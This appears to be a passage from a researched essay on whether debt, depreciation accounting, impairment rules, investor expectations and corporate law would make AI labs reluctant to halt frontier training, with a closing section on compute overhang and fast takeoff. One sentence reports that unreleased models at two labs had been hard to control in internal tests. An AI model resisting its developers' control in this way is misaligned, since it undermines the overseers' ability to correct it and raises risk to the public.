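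Labs borrow less than neoclouds. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had no debt and spent only $46 million in a quarter on capital equipment. But the payments it has promised suppliers can create incentives similar to those of debt. If OpenAI would go bankrupt without rapid growth, its shareholders have little to lose from a dangerous attempt at growth, and Oracle and other suppliers would bear much of the loss if the attempt failed.

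Research on whether companies behave this way is mixed. Assaf Eisdorfer's *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008) found that distressed companies were more willing to invest when uncertainty was high, as the theory predicts. Erik Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) found that oil and gas companies did less risky exploratory drilling as their debt burdens grew, particularly when they faced stricter lenders. CoreWeave's lenders have set strict terms, but a lab's suppliers may have less control over what the lab does.

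The theory also assumes that managers serve shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its public-benefit purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the company's directors. Those directors would have more freedom than most boards to refuse a profitable gamble, but the company would still have to pay its suppliers.

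Debt can prevent redeployment even after a company has stopped. Suppose all firms halt and one company's cluster is worth $3 billion. Spending $1 billion to adapt it for permitted work would raise its value to $5 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. But if the company owes $6 billion, the lenders would receive the whole $5 billion, and the shareholders would refuse to fund the conversion because they would lose their $1 billion.

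Stewart Myers analyzed this problem, now known as debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). If only one firm halted, the problem would mostly disappear, because the cluster would already be worth more than the debt and shareholders would keep the gain from any further improvement. If the halt were general, lenders might have to forgive some debt or pay for the conversion themselves.

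### Do lenders care what the chips compute?

Little of this would prevent a single firm from halting, because lenders want to be paid and do not mind what their chips are used for. CoreWeave's lenders watch the customer's payments, breaches and changes to contract value. A solvent lab that moved from training to inference and kept paying its bills would give them no reason to object. In the $12 billion example, the lenders would want the firm to stop.

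But over several years, a lab's ability to pay depends on what its chips are used for. Anthropic has committed to payments that its current revenue cannot cover, and OpenAI's gap is larger. Their suppliers need the revenue that the labs expect better models to bring, even if they don't care about training itself. If every lab stopped training, paying would become a problem for all of them at once, even if the chips were fully used.

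A stronger version of the reply is that bankruptcy would change who owned the equipment without destroying it. The satellite phone company Iridium spent more than $5 billion on its network, went bankrupt in 1999, and sold its assets for about $25 million the following year. The satellites kept working, and the buyers could run the business profitably because they didn't have to earn back the original cost.

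Bankruptcy can also release a company from contracts it could not otherwise leave. American law lets a bankrupt tenant reject a building lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. For Anthropic's Kentucky leases, the claim would be about $2.9 billion instead of $19 billion, and Anthropic might pay only part of it. The limit generally does not protect a guarantor that is still solvent, which helps explain why TeraWulf's lenders value Google's support.

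Still, the prospect of bankruptcy would influence a lab's leaders before it happened. Shareholders usually lose most or all of their money, executives often lose their jobs, and the company may lose its independence. This gives leaders a strong reason to keep a dangerous but profitable project going, even if the chips would be safe with another owner.

A single firm's bankruptcy would not necessarily end the dangerous work either. As in any sale when only one firm halts, the highest bidder for the chips could be a less cautious lab, and a court acting for the creditors would normally favor the highest bidder.

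The bitcoin miner Core Scientific spent about 13 months in bankruptcy and kept its machines running throughout. A neocloud that went bankrupt after a general halt would have little to run. If its bankruptcy lasted as long, its accelerators would use up roughly a fifth to a quarter of their working lives before creditors settled who owned them.

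## Do depreciation schedules make stopping look more expensive?

A company that owns its chips and has no debt can stop an AI project without missing a payment. It may still have to report a large loss, whose size depends partly on how quickly it has depreciated the chips. The loss takes no cash out of the company. But boards and investors watch reported profit, and bonuses can depend on it, so managers may try to avoid reporting the loss.

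### How long do companies expect servers to last?

When a company buys servers, it pays the supplier at once but spreads the expense over the servers' useful life, the number of years it expects to use them. This is called depreciation. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. If servers cost $1 billion, the yearly expense is $167 million over six years or $333 million over three. The part of the price that the company has not yet charged is the servers' book value.

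Depreciating chips over a shorter life lowers a company's profit in the early years and raises it later, but doesn't directly change how much cash it has. Its tax bill stays the same because tax law sets its own depreciation schedules. The choice of schedule could affect cash indirectly if a loan limit depended on the chips' depreciated cost, as some of CoreWeave's do.

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compared the latest annual reports of five large owners. The table adds Oracle, which reassessed its servers at the start of its 2025 fiscal year, according to the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet.

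| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some | Cut some from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 in January 2023 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 in June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 in January 2023 |

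Amazon shortened the useful lives it uses for depreciation on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon explained that technology was changing faster, particularly in AI. The shorter lives reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while the longer lives raised Meta's by $2.59 billion.

Microsoft has also extended the depreciation period for its data center buildings from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. After ten years, a $15 billion data center would have a book value of $9 billion instead of $5 billion. The higher value is reasonable if new tenants take over the building. In a general halt, Microsoft would have an extra $4 billion to write off.

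### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that big technology companies assumed much too long a useful life for their chips. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating Oracle's profits by 26.9 percent (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's chips have product cycles of two to three years, and Burry called extending their useful lives on paper a common fraud.

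Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that customers were still heavily using its A100 chips from 2020. *“Big Short” Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo* reports that Burry answered that he was worried newer chips might become obsolete between 2026 and 2028.

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) argues that two companies can honestly choose different useful lives for the same chip, because accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset. A company that plans to sell its chips early should subtract the expected resale price before it spreads the cost. If it buys $1 billion of servers and expects to sell them for $500 million after three years, it records $167 million of depreciation a year, the same as a company that keeps them for six years until they are worthless. Companies that assume too long a life also have to report the error eventually.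 Amazon, for example, took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

Cooper does think early depreciation may be too low, because US rules, unlike international rules, do not require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately when they have different lives.

The rental market of 2026 mostly suggests that three years is too short a depreciation period, at least for older chips. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) calculated what an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would have earned at market rents if customers used it 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it would have earned about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and it should earn around $12,000 a year for the next three. An owner who had written the chip off over three years would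 have recovered its price and still have a useful machine.

Zeoli concludes that a six-year depreciation period is about right but that straight-line depreciation is the wrong method. The chip earns half its income in the first two years, while straight-line depreciation stays at $6,667 every year. A standard front-loaded method would charge $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth, which follows the income much more closely.

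This evidence doesn't settle whether Burry is right about Blackwell chips. Current rents reflect a shortage, and Ornn estimated that the B200's rent would fall by about two-thirds by the fourth year. That rent would probably still cover the chip's running costs, so a six-year life could be accurate even if the chip loses most of its value much sooner.

Some critics define a chip's life more strictly. According to Fortune (2026), investment researcher Chris Brightman considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. This is a sensible test of whether the purchase was a good investment, but a poor guide to when the owner should switch the chip off, because the purchase price is sunk by then.

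Companies that use long useful lives also assume that their chips will have second uses. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, expects the most demanding training hardware to be moved to other work as it ages, which would extend its life. It still expects companies to shorten their schedules from six years to five. In a single-firm halt or a training halt, the chips would be moved to other work earlier. A general halt would eliminate most of the second uses, so the assumed useful lives would be far too long, even if they are reasonable today.

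### What happens to profits when a company stops buying

Depreciation lags behind spending, so rapid growth makes profits look better. Zeoli calculates that if a fleet grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of its chips are at most two years old, the age at which chips earn the highest rents. Straight-line depreciation then equals 31 percent of the fleet's net cash, compared with 40 percent in a fleet that doesn't grow.

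If labs and cloud companies cut their chip orders after a training halt, their cash position would improve immediately. But on Zeoli's figures, their reported margins would gradually fall by about nine percentage points, even if every existing chip earned as much as expected. A single firm that stopped buying would see the same effect, and rivals that kept growing would look more profitable by comparison.

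### When must a company write its chips down?

An impairment is an accounting loss that a company books when it can no longer expect to recover an asset's recorded value. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) outlines how US and international rules test for impairment. All six companies in the table above report under US rules.

| | US rules | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the company compares with book value | All the cash it expects from using and finally disposing of the asset, with no discount for waiting | The higher of the resale value, after selling costs, and the discounted value of future cash |
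| Loss if book value is higher | Book value minus fair value | Book value minus that higher figure |
| Can a later recovery reverse the loss? | No | Yes |

The US test is easier to pass because a dollar in five years counts as much as a dollar today. It also relies on management's forecasts, which Rajgopal says tend to be optimistic. A company runs the test only when something suggests a problem, such as a steep fall in the equipment's market price or a major change in how the company uses it.

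Moving a training cluster to inference is a major change of use, but the cluster can easily pass the impairment test if the inference makes money. When a company cannot separate the cash that each asset brings in, it usually tests the whole group together. A lab that constantly moves chips between training, research and serving customers may therefore be able to treat much of its fleet as one group. Profits from customers could then hide a loss on an idle cluster.

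A company that decides to sell its chips has much less freedom. It must immediately reduce their book value to the expected sale price minus selling costs, if that is lower. If it abandons the chips, it must expense their remaining book value, minus any scrap value, by the time it stops using them. Temporarily idle equipment does not count as abandoned, so the company can keep depreciating it as before and include the cash it expects after a restart in its forecast. Executives who want to avoid a write-down therefore have a reason to describe a halt as temporary and to keep chips that someone else would put to better use.

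Which company records the loss depends on how the lab gets its computing. A lab that buys computing as a service has no chips on its books, so its supplier would report the impairment. A lab that leases particular equipment usually records its right to use that equipment as an asset, and the same US test applies to it. Chipmakers face a stricter rule on unsold stock, which helps explain why Nvidia booked its H20 charge so soon after the export restriction.

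### The $12 billion cluster in the accounts

In the invented example, a company paid $12 billion for its cluster two years ago. If it depreciates the whole cluster over six years, it has charged $4 billion so far, leaving a book value of $8 billion. If it had chosen three years, it would have charged $8 billion, leaving $4 billion. (A real company would depreciate the buildings more slowly, so both book values would be higher.) The table shows what the company reports if it stops and sells the cluster for its redeployment value.

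| | Six-year schedule | Three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation in the first two years | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Book value today | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| One firm stops and sells for $7 billion | Loss of $1 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| All firms stop and the cluster sells for $3 billion | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $1 billion |

The company receives the same cash and reports the same total cost over the years on either schedule. That total is the sunk part of the example's original $12 billion, which is $5 billion if the company stops alone and $9 billion if all firms stop. The longer schedule only delays more of the cost until the day the company stops, when it looks like a consequence of stopping.

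If the company keeps the cluster and uses it for inference, it may never record the loss as a write-down. Suppose it is the only company to stop, and inference would bring in $2.2 billion a year after running costs for another four years. That income totals $8.8 billion, and is worth about $7 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. US rules require no impairment, because the undiscounted total is more than the cluster's $8 billion book value. The company charges $2 billion of depreciation a year and reports an annual profit of $0.2 billion. International rules use the discounted value, so under them the company would have to report a $1 billion loss immediately.

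On the three-year schedule, the company could not raise the book value to the market value of $7 billion. It would charge the last $4 billion in the third year and then report three very profitable years with no depreciation.

If all firms stop, a value of $3 billion implies future cash of about $3.8 billion. That is below book value on both schedules, so US rules would require a write-down of $5 billion on the longer schedule or $1 billion on the three-year one. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the company would report no impairment on the three-year schedule, because $3 billion today would correspond to $4.2 billion of future cash, more than the $4 billion book value.

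Chip prices suggest that the loss from a training halt would fall mostly on the newest hardware. A $40,000 H100 from late 2023 has a book value of about $20,000 on a six-year schedule, and sellers ask $30,750 for refurbished ones. If a training halt reduced that price by a third, as estimated earlier, the owner could still sell for about $20,600 and report no loss. An owner who had just paid $40,000 for a chip would lose around $13,000. After a general halt, the older chip would be worth at most about $3,400, so its owner would lose more than 80% of its book value.

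### Do managers keep poor projects to avoid a reported loss?

Experiments suggest that book values influence people even when they know those values are irrelevant. In *The effect of firms' depreciation method choice on managers' capital investment decisions*, Jackson (2008) asked participants acting as managers whether to keep or replace an existing machine. The participants knew that replacing it would bring in more cash. Some worked for a firm that used straight-line depreciation, and others for a firm that used an accelerated method, which charges more in the early years. The old machine had a higher book value under the straight-line method, so replacing it reduced reported profit by more. Participants in that group were less likely to replace it. They also felt that the machine had given the firm less value so far, as if the remaining book value were unused service.

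*Testing the sunk cost effect in publicly traded manufacturing companies* (Rai, Kerstein and Farmer, 2025) reports that the participants were students, so the experiment shows that the bias exists but provides little evidence of how strong it is in a boardroom.

A second set of experiments more closely resembles the sale of a used cluster. In *The effect of depreciation method choice on asset selling prices*, Jackson, Rodgers and Tuttle (2010) found that people accepted lower prices for assets with accelerated depreciation than for identical assets with straight-line depreciation. The difference remained even when they knew the asset's fair value. Published rental prices may therefore not overcome a company's reluctance to sell below book value. A company with a cluster on its books at $8 billion might refuse a fair offer of $7 billion and hold out for more while the chips aged.

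A company that capitalizes research spending, or records it as an asset, must write that asset off if it abandons the project. Seybert (2010), in *R&D Capitalization and Reputation-Driven Real Earnings Management*, had MBA students act as managers of a research project. Those who had started the project were more likely to overinvest in it when the spending was capitalized. The effect was strongest among people who tend to adjust their behavior to make a good impression, which suggests they were protecting their reputations.

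The original article also contained a survey of executives, but Seybert retracted those data because of concerns about their source. *Experienced Executives' Views of the Effects of R&D Capitalization* reports a replacement survey of 79 executives, with similar results. The executives expected a manager to be more likely to continue a failing project if the company had capitalized it. They also said they would recommend continuing one to avoid missing analysts' profit forecasts. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, but they come from the kind of people who would make the decision.

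This problem is small for AI models themselves. Microsoft (2026) says in its annual report that it treats the cost of AI training as a research expense and capitalizes software costs only from shortly before release. If it abandoned a model halfway through training, it would have little or nothing to write off. The chips would still be on its books as assets, but it could assign them to other work without a loss. A company that accounts for training this way would face the incentive Seybert studied mainly if it also had to sell or scrap the hardware.

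Evidence from real companies is mixed. *Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of the Corporate Income Tax* (Edgerton, 2012) found that American investment tax credits, which raise reported profit, increased investment more than faster tax depreciation, which saves cash without affecting reported profit. *Economic consequences of firms' depreciation method choice* (Jackson, Liu and Cecchini, 2009) found that firms using accelerated depreciation invested significantly more than firms using the straight-line method, and that firms that switched to straight-line then invested less. The second result fits the experiments, but firms choose their methods, and those with fast-aging equipment may have good reasons both to depreciate it quickly and to replace it often.

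Rai and colleagues looked for the effect in 41,705 yearly reports from American manufacturers between 2003 and 2024. Higher depreciation predicted higher investment the following year, which they interpret as a sunk-cost bias. But high depreciation can also mean that equipment is wearing out. The effect is also tiny, at about 1.6 cents of extra investment per extra dollar of depreciation.

Capitalizing research may make bad projects harder to drop, but it can also improve decisions by making managers less likely to cut good projects. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (2023) studied British companies around the time new rules required many of them to capitalize some research. Companies that switched to capitalizing research stopped cutting it to reach profit targets, and their research investment became more efficient.

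This research makes it plausible that the prospect of a write-down would delay some decisions to stop. It gives little reason to think a write-down would prevent a rich company from stopping if its leaders were convinced of the danger. The largest loss in the example, $5 billion, would have been 3 percent of the $165.9 billion Microsoft earned before tax in its 2026 fiscal year. A neocloud has much less profit to absorb such a loss and owns little besides its chips, so it would be more tempted to keep them running, or at least to avoid selling them at a price that revealed the loss.

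## Can investors' expectations lock in a firm whose hardware is redeployable?

A halt could reduce a company's market value by far more than the write-down, because a write-down covers only money already spent, while the share price depends mostly on what investors hope the company will earn. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, at $83 each. They closed that day at just over $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) reported that the loss took four trading days. The same sum would build and equip twelve of the one-gigawatt sites described earlier. Yet Anthropic rents most of its compute, and the chips could do the same work after the fall.

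### How much of the price is growth?

A company's market value has three parts: its cash, what the business would be worth if it never grew, and whatever investors pay on top for growth. If M is the market value, C the cash, R yearly revenue, m the operating margin, t the tax rate and r the yearly return that investors want, the growth part is

G = M − C − R × m × (1 − t) / r

Anthropic's market value, M, was about $1.23 trillion on December 4, when the shares closed at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it listed, and the listing raised $119.5 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). If all of that went to the company, its cash, C, is about $250 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion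 at an annual rate. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, assumed a long-run margin of about 27 percent when he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). With that margin, a 21 percent tax rate and a 10 percent return, the business would be worth $145 billion without growth. Subtracting that and C from M leaves $835 billion, or 68 percent of the market value, attributable to expected growth.

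The table shows how this share changes with the two least certain inputs. The lowest margin is the one Anthropic reported for the third quarter, after adjustments, and the highest is a guess at what it might earn if it stopped paying for training.

| Operating margin | Investors want 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 74% | 75% | 76% |
| 27% | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| 40% | 58% | 62% | 65% |

How investors treat Anthropic's cash matters more. Anthropic has promised its suppliers more cash than it holds, and if investors ignore the cash for that reason, growth makes up 88 percent of the price.

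Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects that in such valuations the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast this industry five years ahead. The subtraction avoids part of this problem by taking the market price as given, but that price depends on the forecasts Phalippou distrusts. Damodaran expects revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, 15 times the present rate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated a buyer's return at a price of $2 trillion, which bankers were reportedly considering in October. The buyer would earn 11 to 14 percent a year for a decade if next year's revenue were $193 billion, but 2 to 4.5 percent, less than on a government bond, if it were $82 billion.

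### How much of the growth needs better models?

Nobody publishes this split, but one can estimate it by supposing that Anthropic never releases a better model. In the table, revenue then rises or falls for three years and stays level afterward, with the same 27 percent margin and 10 percent return.

| Revenue after three years | Value of the business | With cash | Fall in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
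| Half the present level | $78 billion | $329 billion | 73% |
| Unchanged | $145 billion | $396 billion | 68% |
| Double | $275 billion | $526 billion | 57% |
| Triple | $403 billion | $654 billion | 47% |
| Five times | $657 billion | $908 billion | 26% |

It seems reasonable to assume that revenue would double or triple if training halted, since many businesses have barely begun to use existing models. Damodaran's worst case for 2036, revenue of $200 billion, is also about three times the present rate. If revenue did double or triple, 69 to 84 percent of the growth in Anthropic's price would depend on more capable models. If existing models could bring in five times as much revenue as they do now, the figure would be only 39 percent.

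The top row is closer to a single-firm halt, in which customers can leave for better models elsewhere, and there is some evidence that they would. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models had fallen behind in practical use. A fall in revenue would hurt more than the table suggests because Anthropic's minimum payments to suppliers would not shrink. In a general halt, the business would earn almost nothing, those payments would exceed its cash, and the shares would probably be close to worthless.

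Microsoft has much less at stake. Its yearly pre-tax profit of $165.9 billion, taxed at 18 percent, would be worth about $1.7 trillion to investors who wanted an 8 percent annual return and expected no growth. The company's market value ranged from under $3 trillion to about $4 trillion during 2025. Expected growth would account for 43 percent of the lower value and 58 percent of the higher one. If investors wanted a 10 percent return, those figures would be 55 and 66 percent.

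Much of that growth would come from office software and ordinary cloud computing. If half of it comes from AI, and that half depends on better models as much as Anthropic's growth does, then 15 to 24 percent of Microsoft's share value depends on better models. The range is 7 to 12 percent if AI provides a quarter of the growth, and 22 to 36 percent if it provides three-quarters. So a training halt might cost Microsoft's shareholders about as much as an ordinary bad year in the stock market, while Anthropic's shareholders would lose around half their money.

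### Shares fell while rents rose

A chip can evidently earn more while investors pay less for the companies that make it, as seemed to happen in autumn 2026. According to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), by late November Nvidia's shares had fallen almost by half from their October high, wiping out more than $2.7 trillion, while Silicon Data's index put the rent of an H100 at about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60 percent more than a year before.

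However, the rent rose over a year, while the shares fell within weeks. During those weeks, the rents described earlier were mixed, and several newer chips became cheaper to rent in late November. The H100's rent was still below its level in September 2024, when the index began.

Nvidia is a poor test in any case, because it sells chips rather than renting them out, as CoreWeave does. CoreWeave's chief executive said that prices for its A100 and H100 chips rose 30 to 50 percent from one quarter to the next, but its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week in October. Contracts explain part of this, because CoreWeave can charge a higher market rent only when a customer renews. Debt explains more, as Parekh reported in October that bond investors saw a more than 60 percent chance that the company would fail to meet its obligations.

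A shortage of financing could have pushed the two values apart. Parekh also noted that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. When companies cannot borrow, they order fewer new chips, which hurts Nvidia's shares, and they compete harder to rent existing chips. The political limits on new data centers would have the same effects. Neither explanation requires investors to have lost faith in AI.

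Interest rates also affect valuations, and Duprey lists rising government bond yields among the reasons for Anthropic's fall. If investors want 11 percent a year instead of 10, a dollar of profit due in 15 years loses 13 percent of its present value, while five years of rent from a chip loses 2.5 percent. A company valued for its distant profits can therefore fall sharply while its equipment keeps nearly all its value. A training halt would also reduce those distant profits.

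### How a share price affects decisions

A fall in the share price takes no money from the company, but it can affect a decision to halt when the company needs to raise money, when its staff own shares, or when investors judge its managers on recent results.

New money is the most direct of these. A company that raises $50 billion when it is worth $1.2 trillion gives new investors 4 percent of its shares, and if it is worth $500 billion it gives them 9 percent. Current owners would dislike giving up the larger share but could accept it. The danger is greater for a company that cannot raise the money at any price. SB Energy, which is to build data centers mainly for OpenAI, needs $174 billion and has put its share sale on hold, according to Parekh. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz points out that it had spent very little of the money it had raised, and its operations brought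 in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A lab is probably freest to stop just after it has raised money, and OpenAI has not yet raised money on the public market. It plans to list in 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

Staff have a more personal interest. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Most of their wealth therefore still depended on the share price afterward. If one lab halted training and its shares fell, its researchers could join a rival whose shares were rising. If all the labs halted, no rival could offer them the same work, and all the labs' shares would probably be falling.

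In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein explained how concern with today's share price can distort decisions even when investors are perfectly rational. Suppose a manager can add $1 to this year's profit through a step that costs the firm $1.20 in later profits, in today's money. Investors cannot see the step, so they take the extra dollar as a sign of lasting strength and value the firm $5 higher. A manager who is about to sell a fraction w of their shares gains 5w and loses 0.2 × (1 − w) on the rest, so the step pays if w is more than about 4 percent. Investors eventually learn to expect such steps and lower their valuation of every firm to account for them. Managers still have to take them, because a firm that didn't would look weaker than it is.

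A lab that delays a model for safety can face the same problem. Its revenue falls behind expectations, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the model is dangerous or merely disappointing. Outside evaluators would help by confirming the reason for the delay. A legally required halt to training would remove the confusion, because every lab would be delayed regardless of how good its model was.

But short-termism can also favor a halt. Stein's managers typically sacrifice investment, and training is an investment that companies deduct from profit immediately. A lab that stopped training and used the freed chips to serve customers would report higher profits for a while. In a survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published in 2005, 80 percent of the American finance executives surveyed said they would cut spending such as research and advertising to meet a profit target.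 Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies slowed the growth of research and capital spending in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares became available to sell.

Which way investors push a firm depends on the measure they watch. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) says he expected investors to price Anthropic and OpenAI on what he calls buzzy metrics, such as recent revenue scaled up to a year. Managers judged that way have a reason to release models early. Microsoft's investors pay more attention to profit, and some might welcome lower spending on AI.

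### What the law allows directors to do

Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely overrule a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, although directors sometimes say that the law obliges them to maximize profit. Microsoft's board could defend a halt by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. Its defense would be weaker if it said that shareholders' interests did not matter, which is roughly the position a Delaware court rejected in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about the founders of Craigslist. Directors can also be sued for neglecting safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker who had set up no board-level system for monitoring food safety before an outbreak killed three people.

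As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. Courts accept how its directors balance these interests unless the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or chose something no sensible person would approve. The directors would therefore have a good defense if they halted, but the public could not force them to halt, because only shareholders can sue over the balance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the shares, which would be a sensible precaution if those investors believed the directors would use their freedom.

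OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, and its directors have a stricter rule on paper. The terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025 require them to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use, depending on its safety assessments. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under a separate company policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether the risk assessments are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

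The prospectus also contains a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These warnings make a later halt easier to defend, since shareholders could hardly claim they had not been warned of the risks.

They promise very little, though. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. He also thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. If he is right, investors bought shares on the understanding that Anthropic might hold back a model but would keep competing.

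Outside shareholders have little power to punish a halt by voting. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the trust can elect most of the board, so nobody can take over the company and replace its leaders against their will. Sharma notes that an outside investor who wants to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of these founders and employees, unlike the trustees, have most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares.

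Sharma proposes that boards test a safeguard by asking the finance chief to model how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay. Anthropic would easily pass the cash part of this test. It owes suppliers about $18 billion in a typical quarter of the coming year and could pay that seven times over from its savings, even without the money from its listing. The test would be harder to pass on forecasts and pay, because both depend on the share price.

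OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential, so its investors have no comparable public document to read.

### Labs that slowed down anyway

Investors' expectations probably don't bind the labs tightly, since the labs' leaders spent 2026 asking for slower development. Amodei did so in September, weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, and the company still completed the largest share sale on record. The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run overlapped with its first weeks on the stock market, and OpenAI paused training twice while it was preparing to list. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests.

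The calls for slower development are weak evidence, because a lab that is afraid to stop alone would ask for a limit that binds everyone. The pauses are better evidence because they were costly, but they lasted only weeks and left investors' expectations of growth intact. Holding back a finished model also costs revenue, but the lab can still use the model for its own research, and investors may even see it as a sign of future growth. None of these labs has yet told shareholders that it will give up better models for years, the step that would remove most of the $835 billion.

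### If every lab has to stop

A shared training halt would remove the competitive penalty but still lower valuations. On the earlier assumptions, Anthropic's market value would fall by about half in a shared halt and by nearly three-quarters if it stopped alone. Its leaders should therefore prefer the shared halt, and so should managers whose pay depends on how they do against rivals. A lab that still needed to raise money might not. If one lab halted, investors could move their money to its competitors, but in a shared halt they might leave the whole industry at once, and OpenAI would then find it very hard to go public.

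Investors who own shares in all the AI companies would rank the halts the other way around. If Anthropic alone stopped, its customers would go to OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, and these investors would recover much of what they lost. A training halt would cost them far more, but it could also benefit them, because they own shares in everything else that an AI catastrophe would destroy. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A training halt that took 10 percent off the value of a broad portfolio would be worth it in purely financial terms if it lowered the chance of losing everything by about 10 percentage points. The halt would have to remove the danger entirely on Amodei's lower figure, and somewhat over a third of it on his higher one. An investor who plans to sell within a year would bear the loss from the halt and have little reason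 to count the benefit.

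## Does redeployable compute also make a halt easier to reverse?

A halt reduces danger only while it lasts, and a lab that moves hardware off a dangerous project can usually move it back. After selling its Olestra factory, Procter & Gamble would have needed a new one to resume production. A lab that switches a training cluster to inference still has the saved state of its training run, and its engineers can undo the switch because most of it is software.

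A lab that stops alone can make it harder for itself to restart by renting out its chips for years. This costs money, because five-year contracts pay only a quarter to a half of the short-term price, and it reduces danger only if the tenant does something safer with the chips. If all labs stop, most of the chips stay with companies that know how to train on them, and each company must worry that another will restart first.

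### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a halt and allows faster progress once the halt ends. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that if an international agreement dissolved, the overhang could cause a very fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The group worries less about a pause by the United States alone, which could last only about a year before China caught up. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

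Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster a takeoff could be after a pause. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China, in which software progress pauses around 2030 while the two countries keep adding chips. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. If each tenfold increase makes a takeoff five times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates, that growth would shorten a year-long takeoff to about two weeks. By 2040 compute would have grown another hundredfold. New algorithms would accumulate too, because companies could still research and publish methods that the agreement forbade them to use.

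How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. Forethought points out that if extinction was already 99 percent likely, a faster takeoff could hardly raise the risk. If the risk was 10 percent, a failed pause could raise it a lot.

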